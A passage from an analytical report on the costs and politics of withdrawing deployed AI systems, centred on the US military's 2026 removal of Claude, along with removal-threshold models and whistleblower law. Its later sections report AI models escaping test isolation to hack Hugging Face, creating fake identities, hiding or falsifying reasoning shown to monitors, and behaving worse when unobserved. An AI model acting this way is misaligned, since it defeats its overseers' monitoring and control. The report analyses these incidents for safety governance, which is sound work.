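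The break also helped participants understand their work better and feel that it was more their own, and two found other people more helpful than a language model. The study was small, and Oh and colleagues chose participants who relied heavily on these tools, so we can't tell from it how typical their reactions were. Participants also knew when access would return. Putting a task off makes sense during a four-day break or a four-hour outage, but not when the system is gone for good.

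Estimates of the losses from removal can also be too high. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They found that autonomous coding agents and the tools that came before them together increased the number of code changes by 180%. If removal simply reversed this gain, the number would fall by 64%. But the gains in released software were considerably smaller. Across four app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

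They attribute this to human bottlenecks, such as work that people still have to do before a release. A bank that counts all its lost coding activity as lost output would therefore overstate the cost of removal. But the estimate could be too low if the bank's programmers can no longer do what the system did, because writing code would then become the bottleneck and the loss could exceed what the system had originally added.

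### Whether people lose their skills

The best-known evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in about the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

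Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI may have made them less motivated and less focused when working without it.

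The study was observational, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the tool arrived to 1,382 afterwards. Either the different patients or the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. With the tool switched on, the rate was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without AI. That would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas, though it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

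The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A Norwegian trial came closer to testing removal, because it took the tool away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more:

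| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI, but their trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, about as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group may also have improved through practice.

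Using AI can even improve people's skills. Wenbin Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support workers, who stayed faster during outages after several months with an AI assistant. They seem to have learned routines from it. Keeping a skill probably depends on practising it. The doctors in both colonoscopy studies still did the whole examination themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. A programmer who stops writing code, or a clerk who leaves the benefits office, gets no practice, so the colonoscopy results may understate how much skill people lose when AI takes over a job completely.

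### When removal is worth its cost

A simple model shows how dependence changes the decision. It is only an illustration, and all its figures are invented. Let p be the probability that keeping the system leads to a disaster, H the harm the disaster would do, and C the cost of removing the system. The expected harm from keeping it is pH. If removal eliminates the risk, a decision-maker who counts everyone's losses should remove the system when

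pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H

The ratio C/H is the removal threshold, the probability of disaster above which removal is the better choice. Suppose H is $1 trillion. If removal costs $1 billion, the threshold is 0.1%. If the cost grows to $50 billion because more organisations come to depend on the system, the threshold rises to 5%. A 1% chance of disaster would justify removal at the lower cost but not at the higher one, although the system is just as dangerous.

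The operator's own threshold can be much higher. Suppose the company would bear 80% of the cost of removal but only 2% of the harm from a disaster, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Its threshold is 0.8C / 0.02H, which is 40 times the threshold for society:

| Cost of removal | Threshold for society | Threshold for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 4% |
| $50 billion | 5% | 200% |

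In the second case, a company that considers only its own losses would keep the system even if disaster were certain, because the probability of disaster would have to exceed 100% to justify removal. With these shares, the company reaches that point once removal costs $25 billion.

The model can also represent Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose removal costs $1 billion in the first year and the testers put the chance of disaster at 0.05%. The expected harm is $500 million, so the company keeps the system. Two years later the testers know more and estimate 2%, which raises the expected harm to $20 billion. But removal now costs $50 billion, so even a decision-maker who counts everyone's losses keeps the system. The expected harm is below the cost of removal in both years, but someone who expected that cost to rise this much would have had a reason to act earlier, or at least to limit how many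 organisations came to rely on the system.

### How fast to phase a system out

The operator can also phase the system out over weeks or months while the people who depend on it put replacements in place. The US military set out to do this with Anthropic's Claude in 2026. More time makes the change easier, but the danger continues for longer.

Suppose that a phase-out lasting d months costs K/d, where K describes how disruptive the change is. If K is $60 billion-months, a one-month phase-out costs $60 billion and a six-month one costs $10 billion. Suppose also that the system has a probability h of causing a disaster in each month that it remains. For small risks, the expected harm over the whole phase-out is about hHd, so the total cost is

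K/d + hHd

The first term falls as d increases and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −K/d² + hH, to zero gives the cheapest length:

d = √(K / hH)

With H still at $1 trillion and a monthly risk of 0.1%, each month of delay adds $1 billion in expected harm, and the best phase-out lasts about 7.7 months (√60). If the monthly risk is 1%, it lasts about 2.4 months. A tenfold increase in risk shortens the phase-out only by a factor of about three because very fast changes are expensive in this model.

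An operator that bears 80% of the transition cost and 2% of the harm, as before, would remove the system much more slowly, taking about 49 months at the lower risk and 15 months at the higher one. A company that sincerely agrees to remove a system could still leave everyone else exposed for years.

The formula assumes that the danger stays constant until the last day. An operator could reduce it sooner by first turning off the features that worry the testers most, such as the system's ability to run code without approval. People who depend on the system could then have more time for the rest of the change. A fallback ready to take over, such as an older model or a manual procedure, would lower K and allow a faster phase-out.

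Both formulas treat the probability of disaster as known. In practice, one tester might say 0.01% and another 10%. If they are equally credible, the average is about 5%, and the threshold rule gives the same answer as if everyone had agreed on 5%. But when experts disagree this much, a temporary restriction may be worth the disruption while they investigate, and the model doesn't include that option.

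Putting a price on disaster is also questionable. Setting H at $1 trillion treats the disaster as a loss from which the world could eventually recover. If the disaster could kill a large share of humanity or permanently end people's ability to correct their mistakes, H would have to be far larger, and perhaps no sum would be adequate. If removal costs $50 billion, raising H from $1 trillion to $100 trillion lowers the threshold for removal from 5% to 0.05%.

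Shutting down the system can itself do serious harm, which is hidden when all costs are combined into a single figure. If the hospital group loses the system overnight, some patients with urgent conditions may wait too long and die. Thousands of organisations might also move to the same competitor in one week and overload it, so people who had never used the dangerous system would lose service too.

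## The US military's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Defense Department removed Anthropic's Claude, an AI model that many of its own staff wanted to keep. The removal took about seven months, and for part of that time the military was using Claude in a war. This is the closest case to a real test of removing an embedded system against its users' wishes. The GPT-4o protests came mostly from individuals, whereas the military had built software and routines around Claude. The Anthropic models that the government forced offline in June 2026 were too new for many organisations to have built around them.

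### How the military came to depend on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. An agreement worth up to $200 million over two years followed in July.

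Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times. Staff used it to search large datasets, and many wrote software with Claude Code. It was also built into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analyses intelligence and helps the military choose targets. Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, so replacing the model meant rebuilding parts of the platform. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that the military used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, and that one defence official expected disentangling the model to be a "huge pain in the ass".

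Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Anthropic supplied the model, and the Pentagon or a contractor ran it. Anthropic could not see what staff asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a copy once it was in place. The Pentagon both operated Claude and depended on it most. If Anthropic's testers had found that Claude was dangerous, the company could have refused to supply the next version, but it would have had to persuade the Pentagon to stop running the current one.

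### From a contract dispute to an order

The dispute was over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, partly because it thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

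On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that these threats implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

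| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gives the Defense Department six months; Hegseth announces the designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives notice of it |
| 5 or 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
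| 26 March | A federal judge in California blocks the orders for the time being |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 10 September | Michael says that about 90% of the classified work has moved |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation |
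| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

Sources give different dates for the designation because it happened in stages. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) covers Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, while Reuters dates the designation to the formal determination on 3 March. The California ruling dates the removal order to 5 March, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. Either way, the 180 days ran out at the start of September.

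### Phasing out a model during a war

Civilian agencies had no grace period, and many acted at once. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day the president ordered agencies to stop using it, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

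The military kept using Claude because the United States was fighting Iran. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven, which included Claude, was supplying targets in real time and ranking them. Anthropic did not want an abrupt end either. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations.

This continued use is some evidence that the department's leaders did not seriously expect Anthropic to sabotage Claude in the middle of a battle. If they had, they probably would not have let Claude help choose targets. The day after Hegseth made the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

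Many users did not want to give Claude up. One IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model available, and that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor said the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI.

Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way they could undo. Delaying makes sense if you expect the order to be reversed, but if enough people delay, a reversal becomes easier because the old system is still in place when the order is reconsidered.

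Those who complied found some of their work harder because they went back to searching data by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers could also lose agents they had built to search that data. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the phase-out.

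The work Claude had already done posed another problem for contractors. Several trade associations told the court in California that their members had products containing Claude-assisted work but no clear guidance on what the rules required. A contractor may not know which parts of its code Claude wrote.

### What made the removal succeed

Despite all this, the department removed Claude faster than Saunders's estimate suggests. The president and the defense secretary gave the order publicly, so staff could not doubt that their leaders meant it. Refusing was also risky. An official who thought the change wasteful told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

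The deadline also helped, because stalling is easiest when there is no set date. The department also had alternatives to Claude. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals began calling small AI companies too. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

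We can't tell from one case how much each of these factors contributed. The civilian agencies are a rough comparison. They were under the same presidential order, with an even shorter deadline, and moved much faster, most likely because they had built less around Claude.

The department still missed its deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report of the BBC's story, says the department had planned to finish by the end of August and was about two months late because Claude was in several systems. The delay was closer to five weeks if counted from the 180-day limit to the BBC's report on 5 October. Deliberate stalling may have added to the delay, but nobody has shown by how much.

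Accounts also differ on when Maven switched away from Claude. On 10 September Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had switched "months ago", but the BBC's reporting suggests a later date. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the Spanish version from BBC News Mundo, names Maven as the system through which the department used Claude and says that the department has now had to move to other models.

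Other reports don't settle the question. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. One service had therefore decided early, but the tests in June suggest that the department as a whole was still choosing replacements. Both accounts could be roughly right if most of Maven moved off Claude over the summer and some connected systems took longer. Michael had a reason to describe the transition as smooth, because he had led the talks with Anthropic and written the memo that justified the designation. If he is right, a determined operator can replace even a deeply embedded model in less than six months.

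Michael also said that troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok faster than both. But another official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that they can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. That comparison also reflects the limits of the department's general AI platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect it to their email. Still, the official's account suggests that demand for Claude outlasted the removal.

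### Whether the removal will last

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The court also found no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

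In Washington, two of the three appeals judges sided with the Pentagon, holding that it had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The appeals court had refused in April to suspend this second designation, so the removal could continue even while the California judge was blocking the first. The court cited the active military conflict as a reason for that refusal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same conflict had given the military a reason to keep using Claude for a while.

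On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent reported later that month that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials had also urged the court to reconsider. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

The military would not have to take Claude back even if Anthropic won in court. Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier, and the judge noted that it could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing rules. The legal trouble came from measures that went further, such as Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government admitted that this order had no basis in statute. An operator that wants a removal to survive in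 court therefore has reason to avoid measures that the removal doesn't require.

Claude's return may depend more on whether officials want it. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that was not entirely aligned on the company. Parts of the government had already shown interest in Anthropic's newer models. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying one called Mythos around April, during the phase-out.

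### How much the case shows about removing a dangerous system

We can learn something from the Pentagon case about carrying out a removal, but very little about getting one approved. In the invented case, the testers have to convince managers who profit from the system. The Pentagon's leadership wanted Claude gone and had the power to order it, so the first four of the six steps from warning to removal were either unnecessary or easy. If each step has a 0.8 chance of success, as in the earlier illustration, an operator that starts at the fifth step succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 26% for insiders who start at the first.

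The government might also have tried to stop Anthropic from withdrawing Claude if the company's own testers had thought it dangerous. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to provide Claude, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

Removal was probably harder because nobody had found that Claude was out of control. Staff were giving up a tool they liked because of a contract dispute, and some thought the order was stupid. They might have been more willing if they had seen the model do something alarming. But users cannot see the danger in the invented case, so a warning from the company's testers might look to the bank's programmers much like Hegseth's order did to the Pentagon's developers.

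Good substitutes made removal easier. Three large companies had competing models ready or nearly ready, and all of them wanted the work. If all such models had posed the same danger, switching between them would not have helped. The department would have had to fall back on weaker models or Excel, and removal would probably have taken much longer than the estimated seven months.

The military is also better than most organisations at making people follow orders. A company cannot threaten the careers of a customer's staff, but it may not need to if it hosts the system itself and can cut customers off. The Pentagon's job was harder than the invented company's would be, because it had to find and replace Claude across many networks and contractors. The war made it harder still, since a mistake in the changeover could have killed people.

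Saunders estimated that a single certification would take 12 to 18 months, so the department's speed is encouraging. People who depend on a system may overestimate how long they need to replace it, and decision-makers should allow for that. But officials may have met the shorter timetable by testing the replacements less thoroughly, which would have introduced a new risk in place of the old one.

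Seven months was acceptable partly because Claude was not expected to cause a disaster in that time. A system with a 1% chance of causing one each month would have about a 7% chance of doing so over seven months (1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.07). If a disaster had been likely within weeks, the military could have removed Claude in time only by giving it up before the replacements were ready, even though leaders wanted it gone and rivals were waiting to replace it.

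## What insiders would have to show

In the invented case, the testers have to persuade their own company to remove the system, whereas nobody had to persuade the Pentagon's leaders to remove Claude. The testers may fail even if they are right. Suppose they have run hundreds of tests and are sure that the system behaves worse when it cannot detect that it is being tested. If a manager asks how they know, they will have to give an argument about statistics and test design that the manager probably can't check. The hospital group can't check it either, because the testers have agreed to keep their work confidential, and publishing the details might help someone misuse the system.

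The finding could also have an innocent explanation, because testers have to write long, messy, realistic tasks to disguise a test, and any system makes more mistakes on those. The testers may be satisfied that they have ruled this out, but partly because of experience that is hard to write down. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers had only a feeling that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off, and the company launched it because the numbers looked good.

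### Harm, capability and intent

People who argue about whether a system is dangerous may mean different things. The system may have done harm, it may be able to do harm, or it may be trying to. Each would justify a different response:

| Evidence of | Example in the invented case | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | The system deletes a customer's records | Stopping that use at once, and withdrawing the system if the cause is unknown or likely to recur |
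| Dangerous capability | The system can break into well-defended networks | Limiting who can use it and what it can reach, and withdrawing it if those limits don't hold |
| Bad intent | The system pursues a goal its developers don't want, and hides this | Taking it out of every role in which it could do serious damage, even if it has done none so far |

Here, a system counts as having intent if it keeps pursuing something its developers don't want and adapts when they get in the way, even if it has no feelings or conscious plan.

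Evidence of harm is the most persuasive of these, and companies ask for it. When the US government forced Anthropic's two newest models offline in June 2026, it cited a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic replied, according to *The Law of Stop*, that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The models were back worldwide within three weeks, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when the first harm is likely to be small, but not when it could be a disaster, because the evidence would come too late to prevent it.

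Testers can measure a capability before anyone gets hurt. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is easy to agree with because each expert can decide what "sufficiently" means. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. It still planned a broad release, but would at first limit the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Limiting access makes sense if the danger is what a criminal might do with the model, but it helps much less if the danger is what the model might do by itself.

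Intent is the hardest to establish. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. A model might do such things because it wanted to escape control or because it was pursuing its assigned task too zealously.

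Even a real attack can leave open whether to remove an AI system. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test, and some 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm and the capability were plain, but *The Law of Stop* quotes outside investigators who thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scoring worked. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its evaluations while adding monitoring and safeguards, as did Anthropic, whose models had also got into real computer systems. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* predicts that many stakeholders would oppose shutting down a model even after its developer had caught it trying to escape.

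### How honest people can disagree

Suppose that before any testing, the testers and the company's executives agree that there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous. The testers then report two findings. How far each finding should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the finding is if the system is dangerous than if it is harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest when written with odds:

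odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂

Here L₁ and L₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two findings. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The testers think that a dangerous system would produce each finding 60% of the time and a harmless one 15% of the time, so each ratio is 4. The odds become 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%. The executives agree about dangerous systems but think that a harmless one would produce each finding 40% of the time. Each of their ratios is 1.5, so their odds become 2.25 to 19, a probability of about 11%.

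| | Testers | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 5% | 5% |
| After the first finding | 17% | 7% |
| After the second finding | 46% | 11% |

Suppose also that a dangerous system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The testers then put the risk of disaster at about 9% and the executives at about 2%. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and removal costs $50 billion, the removal threshold is 5%, as in the earlier example. The testers should want to remove the system and the executives should want to keep it, even though both groups are honest and count everyone's losses.

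The two groups disagree only about how often a harmless system would fail the tests. They could check by running the same tests on other systems, such as an older model that customers have used for years without trouble. If the older model fails nearly as often as the suspect system, that supports the executives' view. But a company has only a few comparable systems, and nobody can be certain that those are harmless.

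The executives would need seven findings of the same quality in all to reach the testers' 46%. A single new finding would take them from 11% to 86% if both groups considered it 50 times more likely to appear in a dangerous system than in a safe one. The testers would therefore do better to look for one result with few innocent explanations than to collect many ambiguous ones.

The testers could also be overcounting. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent, given whether the system is dangerous. If both findings came from the same quirk in the test software, the second adds little to the first. If the second finding's ratio is only 1.5 once the first is known, the testers' figure falls from 46% to 24%.

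### What insiders did in 2026

Many insiders spoke out in 2026, mostly about where AI development was heading or models the public could not yet use. The largest statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* counts 1,293 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

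The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work. They did not ask for an immediate pause or name any model that a company should withdraw.

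On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

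Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Readers of these posts learned what the researchers had concluded but not which findings had convinced them, so they could not work out their own likelihood ratios and could only decide how much to trust the researchers.

The warnings got attention. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models. Executives also signed a safety accord with President Trump, though efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress. The summer's hacking incidents probably contributed as much to this response as the resignation did. None of these steps involved withdrawing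 a model that customers were already using.

The fears that Mills reported in Axios on 24 November concerned the strongest unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills's sources said these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

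Both companies replied that safety could slow their releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson added that the company had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a fair answer to employees who would reserve the strongest models for internal use. Mills's sources are anonymous and the test results are not public, so outsiders have little more evidence than they had in September.

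These fears don't necessarily apply to the models people use now. An employee who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release may be content with the one already released. The company can also follow that employee's advice without taking anything away from its customers. Withdrawing a deployed model would take away something people depend on, so the testers in the invented case need stronger evidence than Mills's sources do.

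Some unreleased models are already in use, however. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. If the company's testers came to fear a model like that, they would have to convince the company, which would also be the one that depended on it most.

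### What the law protects

Testers who cannot persuade their managers may want to tell someone else, but speaking out can cost them money. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that the law offered him little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a dangerous AI system may be legal.

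California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

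Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who makes a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. They must share these reports with their directors and officers at least once a quarter. Quarterly sharing may be too slow if testers think a disaster could happen within weeks.

The testers in the invented case would probably qualify for protection, because SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Many others who might notice the danger would not qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Luskin (2025) adds in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law also leaves out external auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address these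 risks, though an older California law still protects them if they report a legal violation.

Luskin also objects to the high bar for a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as the model evading its developer's control. A system that wrongly refused benefits to a million people might not count. SB 53 also doesn't protect testers who warn the public or the hospital group, since neither is on its list of permitted recipients.

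Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and these can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for tests is reasonable, because companies might avoid difficult tests if every failure became an official incident. However, it means that the company may not have to report the testers' best evidence. The testers could still report the danger themselves if they had reasonable cause to believe that it was catastrophic.

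The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors and former employees, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. It applies only to suspected breaches of EU law, so it may not cover a danger that no rule addresses. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignored its testers might be breaking the law.

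US federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that would suit the testers, but only if they work for the government. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give AI workers similar protection even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, was still campaigning for the Grassley bill in mid-October.

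Sayidali and colleagues single out New York among the states as protecting more than reports of illegal conduct. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes a September appeal by the state's attorney general for AI workers to report through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish. Anonymity makes reporting safer, but it can make a technical warning harder to assess, because officials may not know how well placed its author was to judge the system.

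### Why an insider's word should not be enough

Insiders can be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. The company released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay did little harm because nobody depended on the model. In the invented case, a false alarm could leave tens of thousands of people waiting for benefits.

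Insiders also influence one another. People who already worry about AI are more likely to take safety jobs, where they then read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. The 1,293 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* therefore represent fewer than 1,293 independent judgments. If a hundred testers rely on the two findings in the earlier example, their agreement adds very little evidence beyond those findings.

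Companies with similar inside knowledge can also reach different conclusions. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber risks. Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since they were judging different models, but outsiders had no easy way to tell.

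Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, and that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour large incumbents. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that both companies published warnings in the same two weeks that they released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. These financial motives are a reason to discount a chief executive's general remarks about the power of AI. They don't explain well why testers would ask their own company to withdraw its main product, since that would probably reduce the value of any shares they held. Testers could still have other motives, such as a grudge against a manager or a wish for a larger safety budget.

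A company can take a warning seriously without accepting it on trust. People with no stake in the system or in the testers' reputations could repeat the most important tests, and the testers could say beforehand which results would change their minds. Meanwhile, the company could impose an easily reversed restriction, such as stopping the system from running code without approval. The executives in the example put the risk of disaster at about 2%, which is too low to justify a $50 billion removal. But a restriction that halved this risk would prevent about $10 billion of expected harm. If it cost $5 billion, the executives should support it even if they thought the testers were probably wrong.

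## Why the people in charge may keep the system running

Suppose the testers convince the company's chief executive that the risk of disaster is about 9%. That is above the 5% removal threshold in the earlier example, so society would be better off without the system. The chief executive may still keep it running, without being reckless or dishonest.

### Why a stop is hard to defend

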